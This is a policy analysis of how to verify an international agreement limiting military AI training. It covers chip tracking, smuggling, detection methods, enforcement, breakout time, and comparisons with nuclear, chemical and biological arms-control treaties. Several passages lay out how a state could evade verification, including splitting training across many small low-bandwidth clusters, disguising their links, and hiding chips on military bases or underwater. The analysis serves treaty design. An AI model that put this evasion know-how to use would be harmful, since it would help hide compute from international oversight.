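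Two other analyses suggest that tracing 98.5% would be difficult. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, investigators could link about 78% of the chips produced (15.7 million of 20.2 million) to the companies that own them. They could probably trace much of the remainder too, which would leave roughly a million chips, or about 5%, unaccounted for. That is more than three times the 1.5% in Plan A. But these chips would have many owners around the world, so one state's covert project would have only some of them.

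The other comes from smuggling. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, in breach of American export controls. This was roughly 3% of the world stock and a third of China's computing power. The estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million because nobody knows how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Prosecutors and journalists have alleged cases that add up to nearly 300,000, and Epoch AI assumes, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, that such cases represent about a quarter of all diverted chips.

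Smuggled chips may not be hidden from the Chinese government. Selling them is legal within China, many dealers advertise openly, and buyers have had no reason to conceal them from officials. China could probably find most of them if it signed an agreement and wanted to comply. But they would also be convenient for a covert project, because official records don't show where they ended up. Diverting a tenth of Epoch AI's median estimate would give such a project 66,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.33% of the world stock. That is within Plan A's range but more than three times its optimistic end of 0.1%. So 1.5% seems a reasonable planning figure for one state's hidden stock, while 0.1% would require both good enforcement and some luck.

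### How accurate is intelligence about hidden weapons?

If sales records leave a gap, governments will rely on intelligence agencies to fill it. One claim is that past intelligence estimates of hidden assets had a median error of 15%, but its source is unclear, so it shouldn't carry much weight. Even a 15% error would be large. China's share of the figures above implies a national stock of about 2 million H100-equivalents, so a 15% error would be 300,000 of them, as many as Plan A predicts a cheat would hide out of the whole world stock.

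There is better evidence about whether intelligence agencies have tended to overestimate or underestimate other countries' nuclear programmes. An article in Good Authority, a website where political scientists write for a general audience, reports research showing that since the 1960s agencies have underestimated progress ten times as often as they have overestimated it, though large errors may be rare. A major exception was the mistaken belief in 2003 that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. If the pattern held for AI, governments would fail to detect covert projects more often than they would suspect projects that didn't exist.

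*Separating isotope facts from fallacies* used declassified documents to examine how American, British and West German intelligence agencies assessed nuclear programmes in India and Argentina. The agencies did not habitually exaggerate the risk unless they anticipated an arms race. Since the United States and China already see themselves as competing in AI, their agencies might exaggerate more than the nuclear record suggests, and a false accusation could destroy an agreement that both sides were keeping.

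### Sales records and chip tracking

Tracking chips from the factory works best for new ones. For existing chips, the records often end with a reseller. C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade, says in its *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) that American rules already require exporters to trace the final users of their chips, but that enforcement still has gaps and intermediaries need stricter checks. Even an accurate record of who bought the chips may reveal little about how they are used. C4ADS describes a Chinese university that has also supplied a ship-design institute belonging to a state-owned defence manufacturer.

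McFaul and Bresnick conclude from procurement documents that the Chinese military is acquiring advanced American chips. A military can buy a few servers at a time through ordinary contractors, so it might not appear in the seller's records.

Some diversions are large enough to notice. According to reports that Epoch AI cites, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA processors, but NVIDIA's inventory of the company's sites found the equivalent of only about 86,000. The missing 50,000 would amount to about 111,000 H100-equivalents, enough for eleven sites like the one in the example. A simple count exposed the gap, but only after the chips had gone. The diversion is still only alleged, and the chips may turn out to be somewhere legitimate.

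### Power, satellites and the sea

A large data centre's electricity demand could help intelligence agencies find it. Scher and Thiergart put the demand of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, so 10,000 would need about 13 megawatts and Plan A's 300,000 about 390. Newer chips need less power for the same computing. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2023 estimate that the world had only about 500 data centres above 10 megawatts. The number has certainly grown, but it is still small enough that agencies could examine every known site of that size and then look for unexplained demand elsewhere.

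Satellites can find a data center's buildings, cooling equipment and power lines. Outside analysts have used them to follow the largest sites, as in the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, but those sites belong to companies that make no effort to hide them. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, detection is much harder when a state deliberately conceals a site, and investigators could not completely rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the larger size would be difficult to conceal. Permission to fly over a country, or data from its power companies, would help investigators, but a cheating government would control both.

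A state could also put its chips under the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* finds that investigators would have their best chance of discovering such a data centre during construction. Few factories can make the pressure vessels, and the ships that lay power cables broadcast their positions. Once the data centre was running, its heat would probably be visible only in very shallow or calm water, though underwater microphones and unmanned submarines might detect its noise. The paper concludes that building underwater is a much harder way to cheat than the alternatives. A state with a suitable tunnel would have little reason to try it.

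### People who might talk

A covert project needs people to run its chips and buildings, and any of them might report it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* puts whistleblowers first among its eight mechanisms for dealing with covert projects. It suggests rewards modeled on those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays people who report financial crimes 10% to 30% of the money it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Whistleblowers who expose a military secret would also need somewhere safe to live, so the paper proposes offering asylum to them and their families.

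The number of people who know matters a great deal. If 500 people know about a project and each has a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a year, the chance that at least one does so is:

1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 92%

The chance that at least one person talks falls to 22% if only 50 people are involved, or if there are still 500 but each is ten times less likely to talk. Armed forces can achieve both by telling few people what the computers are for and choosing staff whose loyalty they trust. The calculation also assumes that each person decides independently, whereas one frightening punishment could silence everybody. Baker and colleagues rate the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes as unclear because it depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are. The Soviet Union kept a large biological weapons programme going for years despite such risks.

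Inspectors could also interview researchers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* estimates that thousands or perhaps tens of thousands of people have skills relevant to frontier AI, so investigators could notice if a few dozen well-known specialists stopped publishing and moved to a closed town. The paper also mentions polygraphs, which scientists have not shown to be reliable for screening, and sting operations to catch researchers willing to join a covert project or chip owners willing to rent or sell to one. But it expects AI systems to take over much of the research. A project that would need 500 people today might need 50 in a few years, leaving fewer who might report it out of conscience or to bring their families to safety.

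### Inspecting a suspect site

None of these methods proves what a building contains. A satellite image might show a guarded hall with large cooling units, and a defector might claim it holds AI chips, but somebody has to go inside to check. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* proposes international search warrants, perhaps with approval from a judge the host country has accepted, so neither side could search at will. Inspectors could then look for chips, examine files and question staff.

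Inspectors would have to arrive quickly, because a state could remove 27 racks in a few days. It would be harder to explain why an empty hall had heavy power cables and liquid cooling. Spare electrical capacity would justify watching the site, but it would not prove a violation.

Several weak detection methods can together deter cheating. If sales records, power and satellite evidence, whistleblowers and inspections each had an independent 20% chance of exposing a project, at least one would succeed 59% of the time. In practice the methods would not be fully independent, because inspectors usually need evidence from one of the other methods to know where to go. A small site on a military base, using smuggled chips and its own generator, could avoid most of them.

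### Training spread over many small sites

A state could divide its chips among many small sites instead of building one large hidden one. MIRI's draft treaty does not require states to register clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents, so 625 unregistered clusters could equal the 10,000-chip site. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) acknowledges that the draft dealt with this threat inadequately. The draft did forbid training a model across chips in different places, but inspectors who found one cluster would see only a small, apparently legal computer room, and the operator could deny that it was part of anything larger.

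The draft counted chips as one cluster if they were in the same place, did a job together, or had links between them faster than 25 gigabits a second in total. MIRI chose that speed because it is faster than almost any home or office connection but slower than the networks developers normally use for training. Methods such as DiLoCo weaken this distinction by requiring less frequent updates between chips. At just under 25 gigabits a second, a cluster could send a 1 TB update in a little over five minutes. If it needed to send one only every 500 steps, and each step took ten seconds, it would spend most of its time computing.

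A simulator built for the MIRI analysis uses published experiments to predict how well such training would work with far more clusters than anyone has tried. MIRI then added a memory limit to the draft, so states would also have to register any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of fast memory, the amount in 16 H100s. The limit matters for older chips because an NVIDIA A100 can have as much memory as an H100 but does less than a third of the arithmetic. An unregistered cluster could contain about 50 A100s under the earlier draft but only 16 under the revised one. MIRI estimates that the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model this way and requires five times as many clusters.

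A project of that kind would need tens of thousands of clusters. MIRI argues that technicians would have to visit each cluster, and that no government could be sure all the technicians would keep quiet. It also argues that a challenge inspection of one site might reveal its connections to the others. The operator could, however, disguise those connections with encrypted links and misleading traffic. MIRI expects the initial search for chips to leave few available for such a project, and thinks the whole operation would be highly unlikely to stay secret.

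This argument is convincing for a frontier-scale model but much less so for a smaller military one. The simulator extrapolates well beyond the experiments it uses, so its cost estimates could be too high or too low. A large military also has advantages that are missing from MIRI's argument. It already has hundreds of guarded sites with server rooms, fibre links between them, and technicians who don't ask why a machine is there. Training a model of GPT-4's size would take 625 such rooms about two months at full efficiency, or about six months if the slow links cut their efficiency by two-thirds. Many of those rooms would already contain computers used for legitimate work.

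The research restrictions that MIRI favours would also limit covert projects, since better algorithms let a hidden cluster do more. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* guesses that criminal penalties would reduce effort on frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. New methods would then reach covert projects more slowly, but the penalties would do little to deter researchers whose own government had ordered them to break the rule.

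### Why secret military bases are hard cases

A secret base makes nearly every method of detection less effective. Power companies may have no record of its electricity use. Scher and Thiergart note that reactors on some aircraft carriers generate up to the low hundreds of megawatts, so a state that can build such reactors could power 100,000 H100s without using the public grid. They also point out that surveillance of underground construction may not distinguish a data centre from any other bunker. Armed forces already dig secret bunkers for command posts, missiles and ammunition.

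The people at a base are also less likely to leak information than employees of a cloud company, and its purchases may be secret by law. Many honest states have guarded tunnels with unusual cooling, so a foreign analyst who finds one has only weak evidence of a covert project. If another state asked to look inside, a host with no AI chips there would have to either expose a real military secret to prove its innocence or refuse and look guilty.

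Covert AI projects on military bases would be easier to find if a treaty banned all large AI clusters there, including declared ones. Inspectors would only have to establish whether a large cluster was present, because any they found would be a violation whatever it was computing. The host could cover unrelated equipment, and inspectors could check the power supply and measure the heat leaving the building before asking to see more. A base with 2 megawatts of electricity could not run a 10,000-chip cluster. Forward bases and ships would need a small allowance for AI computing, as they would under any workable rule.

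The smallest projects would still escape detection. A server with eight H100s needs roughly 10 kilowatts, about as much as a few household ovens, and inspectors will not find every such server on every base. A treaty should probably set its limit high enough that any projects still hidden are not worth the political trouble of searching for them.

### What happens after a detection?

The first evidence of a covert project will usually be ambiguous. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a rival has one, and that a certain kind of satellite evidence would appear in 60% of real cases and 10% of innocent ones. If the evidence appears, the chance that the rival is cheating rises only to 40%:

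(0.10 × 0.60) ÷ (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.10) = 0.40

A 40% probability is more than enough to justify demanding an explanation and an inspection, though few governments would impose sanctions on that basis, let alone bomb a facility. A second, independent kind of evidence with the same error rates would raise the probability to 80%.

Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty could make refusing an inspection a violation in itself, and that other parties could presume the refusal conceals a worse one, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. This would remove the advantage of stalling. It would also put pressure on innocent states with other secrets to protect, so the treaty would need to offer less intrusive ways to answer the suspicion before the presumption took effect.

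If inspectors confirmed a violation, the other parties could start with penalties short of force, such as trade sanctions, a halt to chip deliveries or closer supervision of declared sites. They would want the hidden chips declared or destroyed, along with any model trained on them. The model's destruction would be harder to verify, because a terabyte of weights fits on a pocket-sized drive. The researchers would also remember how they had trained it.

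The other side could also resume its own training. This threat is more credible under an inference-only rule than if both sides had dismantled their declared chips, because the other side would still have them. With 10 million H100-equivalents, it could do in about 11 days as much computing as 300,000 hidden chips do in a year, once it had restored the fast networks and assembled the data and staff. A covert project gains less if the other side can catch up quickly, but it still benefits from using its model in the meantime and keeps any algorithms it discovered.

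Resuming training would punish the violator but end the agreement, which the honest side might want to keep. A government that believed the freeze was protecting it from dangerous AI could prefer to overlook a small violation, and a violator might count on that. Threats of smaller, automatic responses would be easier to believe. For example, the treaty could allow the injured party to do ten times as much supervised training as it could show the violator had done in secret. That would take away the violator's military advantage without releasing both sides from every limit.

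Sabotage and military force are the last resort. Under MIRI's draft, enforcement would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could end with destroying a violator's AI infrastructure. Plan A would place data centres within the rival's reach for a similar purpose. Neither approach works well against a covert project, because the attacker has to know where the chips are. A cyberattack might disable the chips quietly, but it could also fail without anyone outside the site knowing. An air strike on a secret base could kill soldiers, hit a nuclear command post by mistake and start a war, which the agreement was partly meant to prevent.

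These dangers affect deterrence as well as enforcement. If a cheat expects the other side to avoid any serious response, L might be 10 units rather than 40, and the chance of discovery needed to deter it would rise from 20% to 50%. Negotiators could therefore gain as much from agreeing on credible penalties in advance as from better satellites.

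## How does this compare with arms control?

Judging by more than a century of arms treaties, an inference-only rule for military computers would be hard to verify, but not uniquely hard. Nuclear material is probably the closest parallel. The same equipment can serve permitted and forbidden purposes, yet most states have admitted inspectors for decades. The parallel is weakest on speed, because a state that left an agreement on AI chips could start training much sooner than a state that left the nuclear treaty could build a bomb.

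### What makes a technology easy or hard to limit

The political scientists Vaynman and Volpe argue in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that two properties of a technology help explain why states have limited some weapons and not others. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use, and it determines how closely inspectors have to look. Integration is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, and it determines how much else inspectors would learn. For example, an inspector counting battleships at a shipyard may also learn about every other ship under construction there.

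Vaynman and Volpe tested the idea on 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons. Some of the technologies changed over time, so the test covered 29 cases.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | 2 cases, including long-range missiles since 1970 | 16 cases, including warships, artillery and armoured vehicles |
| **Hard to tell apart** | 6 cases, including nuclear and chemical technology | 5 cases: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970 |

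Vaynman and Volpe say a technology falls in a "dead zone" for arms control when it has many uses and its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. Of the five cases in this zone, only biotechnology produced an agreement, and that agreement has no inspectors. They expect military AI to end up there too, and suggest that governments try to limit how states use it instead of what they possess.

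The military and civilian uses of a technology can become easier to tell apart over time. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on long-range missiles, but both countries used the same kinds of rocket and launch pad for missiles and for space flight. The Americans wanted to inspect both, the Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s military missiles were in hardened silos, while space rockets had become larger and flew from well-known launch centres. American intelligence could tell the two apart without inspections, so American negotiators stopped asking for them.

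Satellites are a contrasting case, because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also dock with one to sabotage it. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989, and Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to put the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons.

Military AI chips are harder to tell from civilian ones than military satellites were from civilian satellites. An army and a bank can buy the same H100 and put it in the same kind of building, and switching it between military and civilian use takes only a change of software. But if an inference-only rule covers every chip, inspectors only need to tell training from inference, whether the work is military or civilian. Training and inference differ by a factor of about 100,000 in the traffic between groups of chips, and an interconnect limit would widen that difference, much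 as silos did for missiles.

The comparison with silos is imperfect because the superpowers would have built silos to protect their missiles even without a treaty, whereas an army would accept a cap on its network only to satisfy inspectors. Training methods that need less communication are also making training and running models look more alike, as happened with satellites.

A building full of AI chips is less integrated with other activities than AI in general, so it is easier to isolate. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) places such buildings somewhere between missile silos and biotechnology. They are large industrial sites that use a lot of power, but one cluster may serve commercial customers, intelligence analysts and weapons programmes. An inspector could learn how quickly the state can mobilise its computing and where the bottlenecks are. Moving the chips away from military bases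 would help, because they would then resemble nuclear material, whose civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart but take place at separate sites. Vaynman and Volpe think this separation is why states tolerate nuclear inspectors. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but they raised no military concerns beyond the nuclear industry. They also saw a benefit in letting Moscow confirm that West Germany had no bomb.

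The prediction about AI is less certain than the table may suggest. Vaynman and Volpe left components such as microprocessors out of their data, so AI chips are not among the 29 cases. They say most of the technologies they left out would score badly on both properties, and that no international agreement limits any of them. But they add that states had little reason to want such limits. Five cases are also weak evidence that anything is impossible.

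### Watching what leaves a factory

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. A factory in Votkinsk that had made one of the banned Soviet missiles, the SS-20, went on making a permitted missile. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* reports that thirty American inspectors lived beside the factory for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

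The inspectors had no general right to walk through the assembly halls. They could examine vehicles big enough to hold a banned missile and look inside a few missile canisters each year. This worked largely because a 16-metre missile would not fit in a smaller vehicle.

A network tap applies the same principle to a data centre by checking what crosses the boundary without inspecting the inside. The method is weaker there because a missile has to leave the factory before an army can fire it, while a newly trained model can stay in the data centre and be queried over the same cable as an approved one. The verifier therefore also needs replay and compute accounting. The precedent is still politically encouraging, since two hostile governments let each other's officers live next to sensitive military factories for more than a decade, partly because the arrangement was mutual and the officers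 stayed outside.

The INF inspections were also set to end after a fixed period, and they stopped in 2001. Vaynman and Volpe explain that both governments wanted to limit how much the inspectors could learn, so they agreed to rely on their own intelligence after that. The United States later accused Russia of building a banned cruise missile and left the treaty in 2019. An end date makes some sense once both sides have destroyed their missiles, but it would make little sense for chips, which would still be in place and could start training as soon as the inspectors left.

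### A lawful exit for military uses

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 forbids most states to build nuclear weapons but lets them enrich uranium if they accept checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It doesn't forbid every military use, and a navy may run its submarines on nuclear reactors. The IAEA's model agreement for these checks, known as INFCIRC/153, deals with this in paragraph 14. A state may withdraw nuclear material from inspection for a permitted military activity if it:

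- tells the agency and promises not to use the material in explosives
- agrees with the agency when inspections will stop and when they will resume
- keeps the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the withdrawn material

The agency can't demand classified details or refuse permission because it dislikes the activity.

This clause is the closest arms-control precedent for a military exemption for AI chips, but it requires more of the state than a plain exemption would. Under a similar clause, an army could withdraw 10,000 chips from inspection for a classified command centre if it declared the number, promised not to train large models on them and returned them to inspection after two years.

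However, chips would make the clause much riskier. When a navy returns its uranium, inspectors can measure it, allow for what the reactor burned and look for any shortfall. A chip is the same afterwards whether it has spent two years answering questions or training models. In that time the 10,000 chips could complete about twelve GPT-4-scale runs. An AI version would therefore need to cap how much a state could withdraw. The IAEA's "significant quantity", a unit that represents roughly enough material for one bomb, could serve as a model. For highly enriched uranium it is 25 kilograms of uranium-235. The equivalent for AI might be about 1,700 H100-equivalents withdrawn for a year, which is enough for one GPT-4-scale run.

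Paragraph 14 is also largely untested. No state had used it when Brazil and Australia, which both want nuclear-powered submarines, began discussing arrangements with the agency. Critics have long worried that a government could use a submarine programme as cover for building a bomb, and it would be even easier to use a "command centre" as cover for training AI models.

International inspectors can work on a large scale, as the IAEA does with about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. But Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 verification arrangements in 33 treaties and found that in agreements between two states, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time. In agreements among many states, an international body did the inspecting in 47% of cases. These precedents suggest that if the United States and China signed a treaty with nobody else, American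 officers would inspect Chinese military sites and Chinese officers would inspect American ones, the arrangement both armed forces would like least.

Countries would probably admit inspectors from an international body more readily, but such a body would be harder to staff. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put salaries at $80,000 to $130,000 for nuclear and chemical inspectors, compared with perhaps $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers who work on the most advanced AI. Paying 200 inspectors $1 million each would cost $200 million a year, about as much as 50 modern racks of chips. Governments could afford that, but they might find it awkward to pay an inspector several times as much as the agency's head.

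### Inspections at short notice

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has the strongest inspection rights of any multilateral treaty. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) routinely inspects declared sites, and any member can demand a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory, including at a military base.

The host can protect unrelated secrets through what the convention calls managed access. It may remove papers, cover equipment, log off its computers, limit what inspectors test for in their samples, and let them enter only a few buildings, which they choose at random.

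Even with that last right, managed access suits a search for hidden chips, but it would defeat an inspection of declared chips, where inspectors need to find out what the computers are doing. If inspectors suspect that a bunker hides 27 racks of chips, for example, the host can cover the maps, switch off the screens and still let them confirm that no room contains the racks or the cooling that the racks would need.

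The host can also have about five days' warning before inspectors enter the site. It gets at least 12 hours' notice before they reach the country, and may then take up to 108 hours to let them past the perimeter. That would be enough time to dismantle 27 racks. The convention therefore lets inspectors monitor the exits while they wait, and an AI treaty would need to give them the same right.

No member requested a challenge inspection in the Chemical Weapons Convention's first 25 years. Britain blamed Russia for the nerve agent attack in Salisbury in 2018, but it asked the OPCW for technical help in identifying the poison and did not demand to inspect a Russian laboratory. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states don't use their right to demand inspections when the violator has a powerful ally. Some violators are great powers themselves. The researchers propose that unusual readings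 from monitoring equipment should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation.

This would help with the diplomacy but could create a lot of work. If a treaty covered 100 honest military sites and the trigger misfired at 10% of them each year, inspectors would have ten false alarms to investigate annually. Armed forces might tolerate that if each investigation began with a written question or a check of the power supply, but much less readily if it began with a search.

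The unused right may still have deterred some cheating, although nobody can measure how much. It didn't deter all cheating. The OPCW confirmed in 2023 that member states had destroyed every stockpile they had declared, but its investigators concluded that Syria had used chemical weapons after joining the convention and declaring its stocks.

### A ban without checks

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned a whole class of weapons but did not provide for inspectors. The Soviet Union helped draft it, signed it, and then expanded its biological weapons programme, much of it inside an organisation called Biopreparat that claimed to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people, and the government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed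 one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

This history should lower expectations of whistleblowers. The programme employed tens of thousands of people. If 30,000 of them worked on it for 16 years before anybody exposed its scale, and the chance of keeping the secret that long was 50%, then each person had only about a one in 700,000 chance of exposing it in a given year. Many employees knew little about the purpose of their work, and leaving the Soviet Union was difficult, so the chance of exposure would probably be higher in a more open country.

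In 1992 Russia admitted the programme and agreed with the United States and Britain to exchange visits. Western experts saw several civilian laboratories, but even after its admission Russia never opened its main military ones, which worried them most. The visits stopped within a few years.

Negotiators later spent years trying to agree on verification rules for the convention, but failed. According to Daley, they disagreed about commercial secrets, defensive research and export controls, and the technology made these disputes harder to settle because the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. Inspectors might not have prevented the Soviet programme, since a government that determined to cheat could have hidden it anyway. But Soviet officials reportedly believed that the Americans were cheating too, and inspections in the United States could have weakened that belief.

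Governments can also avoid inspections by excluding from a treaty any activity that would require them. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Scientists couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake using seismometers. If seismometers recorded 100 doubtful tremors in a year and one was a secret test, three randomly chosen inspections would have a 3% chance of finding it and seven would have a 7% chance. Inspectors would have improved those odds by choosing the most suspicious tremors, but Daley argues that both proposals reflected political judgements about acceptable doubt more than scientific measurements. The treaty that followed banned tests everywhere except underground. Military data centres would be the obvious exclusion from an AI agreement.

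### Counting deployed weapons

New START, which took effect in 2011, is the clearest example of a treaty that worked by counting. According to *The Aftermath*, by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the United States and Russia could each deploy up to 1,550 long-range nuclear warheads on up to 700 missiles and bombers. Each could have up to 800 launchers in total, including any not in use. Counting unused launchers made it harder for either side to keep a large reserve and deploy it suddenly.

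A treaty on AI should copy that feature. If it counted only the chips installed in data centres, a state could stockpile chips and network switches in a warehouse and install them all in the week it withdrew. But inspectors would learn much less from counting chips than from counting missiles, because chips can switch between inference and training, while a missile in a silo has only one purpose.

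New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the United States and Russia without an agreed cap on long-range nuclear weapons for the first time since 1972. Inspections had stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, and in 2023 Russia suspended its participation and stopped sharing data. The American government judged that Russia did not go far beyond the limits, though it may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during 2024. In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to respect the limits for another year without verification, but Donald Trump did not take up the offer, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026).

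In November 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping discussed nuclear weapons in Shenzhen at the first summit between their three countries. They promised further dialogue on nuclear risks but announced no concrete agreement, as Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*. China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have over 5,000 each, and China wants them to make large cuts before it accepts any limit. It might take the same position on AI chips, since it has only about a tenth of the world's AI computing power.

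The decline of New START is a serious warning for inference-only verification. The United States and Russia no longer let each other's inspectors count missiles, and FAS finds it implausible that American, Russian or Chinese inspectors will visit one another's territory in the near future. One of its authors has helped develop an alternative in which states use satellites to count missile launchers and bombers, and cooperate to make them visible. Satellites can't see what chips are computing, so an inference-only rule needs foreign equipment inside military sites.

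### Limits on weapons and their uses

Governments could restrict how armed forces use AI instead of restricting training. They might ban certain autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person's decision, or require human control over any launch of nuclear weapons. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping endorsed human control over nuclear use in 2024 but did not agree on a way to verify it.

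Limits on AI weapons are difficult to verify because a banned weapon may look the same as a permitted one. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) gives the example of a "smart" weapon that looks just like a "dumb" one. Inspectors could examine its software, but the owner could install a different version after they left. The paper suggests that continuous monitoring might detect such changes. However, an innocent update just before a war could set off an alarm and convince the other side that it was about to face a banned weapon.

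They also suggest basing limits on features that outsiders can see. If governments feared swarms of small drones that hunt people, for example, they could ban all small armed drones, including those that a person steers. This would forbid some weapons that worried nobody, but inspectors would only have to recognise a small armed drone. Several Cold War treaties did something similar by limiting whole classes of missile, because checking which ones carried nuclear warheads would have been harder.

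States could also regulate behaviour. For example, they could agree how close an unmanned warship may come to other vessels and how it must signal before it uses force, and then watch whether it complies. A rule about nuclear command would be almost impossible to check this way, because outsiders cannot see whether an officer or a computer made the decision, and finding out after missiles had been launched would be of little use.

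*AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives the most detailed design for inspecting a weapon's software. A drone's owner would open only its firing system to inspectors, as a "verification zone". Everything else, including navigation, communication and targeting, could remain secret in a "quarantine zone", which the inspectors would assume to contain AI. They would then trace where the command to fire can come from. The drone passes if the command can come only from a person's control panel, and fails if it can come from the quarantine zone.

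Inspectors could later use a hash of the approved code to check that it hadn't changed. Mittelsteadt also proposes fitting a sensor that records the faint radiation a computer gives off as it runs, since different code would change the pattern. He presents these as ideas for engineers to develop, and says a determined state could probably find ways to fool such checks.

The approach is attractive because inspectors never see how the drone navigates or recognises a tank. But it can show only that a person gave the order. An operator could approve each target within two seconds of the computer suggesting it, and the drone would still pass because the command came from a person.

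Limits on training and limits on weapons would prevent different kinds of harm:

| Harm | Limit on training | Limit on weapons or uses |
|---|---|---|
| An existing model suggests the wrong target and nobody checks | Doesn't help | Helps, if a person must decide and has time to think |
| Small drones hunt people with a model trained on one server | Barely helps, because the model is too small to catch | Helps, if the ban covers the drones themselves |
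| A computer launches nuclear weapons after a false warning | Doesn't help if an existing model could do it | Addresses the danger directly, but rivals can't check it |
| A developer trains a model that people can't control | Helps, wherever the developer works | Doesn't help, because the model isn't a weapon |
| A rival gains a sudden advantage from a much better model | Helps | Helps only with the banned weapons |

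A training limit restrains future AI capability in every field, including many unrelated to war, but it doesn't restrict today's weapons. A weapons limit does the reverse. Governments worried about both future capability and today's weapons would need both limits.

Timing matters more for a limit on training than for a limit on weapons. Lamberth and Scharre think training is the best stage at which to control AI through computing power, because a finished model spreads easily and takes far fewer resources to run than to train. When they wrote, other developers had released open equivalents of OpenAI's GPT-3 after 14 months, and Meta's LLaMA had leaked onto an internet forum. A training limit therefore has to take effect before the dangerous model exists. States can still limit a weapon after it has been built, although Lamberth and Scharre think states find it easier to give up weapons they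 don't yet rely on.

A ban on a use has to hold during war. Lamberth and Scharre cite a study of 48 wars between states in which a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other. In 1940 German bombers hit central London by mistake, Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and restraint over bombing cities soon ended. A training limit, like the Cold War limits on building missiles, mainly has to hold in peacetime, which makes it easier to keep, provided that a government doesn't expect a war long enough for a new model to matter.

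Both kinds of limit depend on their wording. Before the First World War, governments banned projectiles that spread poison gas, and in 1915 the German army released chlorine from canisters instead. A treaty that defined training as creating a new model from scratch would similarly fail to cover reinforcement learning of an existing model.

### How quickly could a state break out?

Breakout is the time a state needs to turn what a treaty lets it keep into what the treaty forbids. It matters because verification is useful only if the other side can still respond. Mittelsteadt quotes the American arms negotiator Paul Nitze, who wanted to detect any militarily significant violation early enough to deny the violator its benefit. Daley applies the same reasoning to AI, writing that a verification regime provides "information, not a warning" if it discovers a training run after somebody has copied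 the model.

Nuclear inspectors adjust their work to breakout time, which is how long a state would need to make a bomb. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of a bomb's worth of plutonium or highly enriched uranium within about a month, but allows a year for low-enriched uranium, which needs much more processing. North Korea, which already had plutonium in spent fuel, announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006.

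The example site would need 61 days to match the training of GPT-4, so if inspectors noticed within a month, the other side would have another month to react. A whole country could do it much faster. At 40% utilisation, 2 million H100-equivalents could do the same computing in about seven hours, and a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, more than twice as large as Grok-3's, in 15 days. A real run would take longer, mostly because the chips are in many different places.

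Most of the delay would come from preparation, which includes restoring the fast networks between racks. How long that took would depend on the treaty. If inspectors had only set a network switch to a slower speed, engineers could undo that within minutes. If they had removed and destroyed the cables and switches, the state would have to buy or make new ones, which could take months at a large site. Negotiators who want long warning should therefore prefer removal, and should have the treaty count spare network equipment as New START counted unused launchers.

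Breakout times can vary widely within a single agreement. In the case of New START, FAS estimates that the United States could load nuclear weapons onto its bombers within days or weeks. Adding 400 to 500 warheads to its submarines would take many months, and refilling 50 empty missile silos would probably take several years. The United States also tested a ground-launched cruise missile 16 days after it left the INF Treaty, but took years to supply such missiles to army units. A state can therefore carry out a test or a training run soon after leaving an agreement, but equipping a whole force takes longer. With AI, equipping the force may also be quick, because a state that already has the chips for inference can copy a new model to all of them in hours.

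The table's breakout times for chemical weapons, biological weapons and AI are rough judgements, because no state has openly left the chemical or biological weapons treaties to rearm, and no AI agreement exists.

| Agreement | Object controlled | Ease of counting | Ease of telling uses apart | Intrusiveness | Breakout after withdrawal | Record of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
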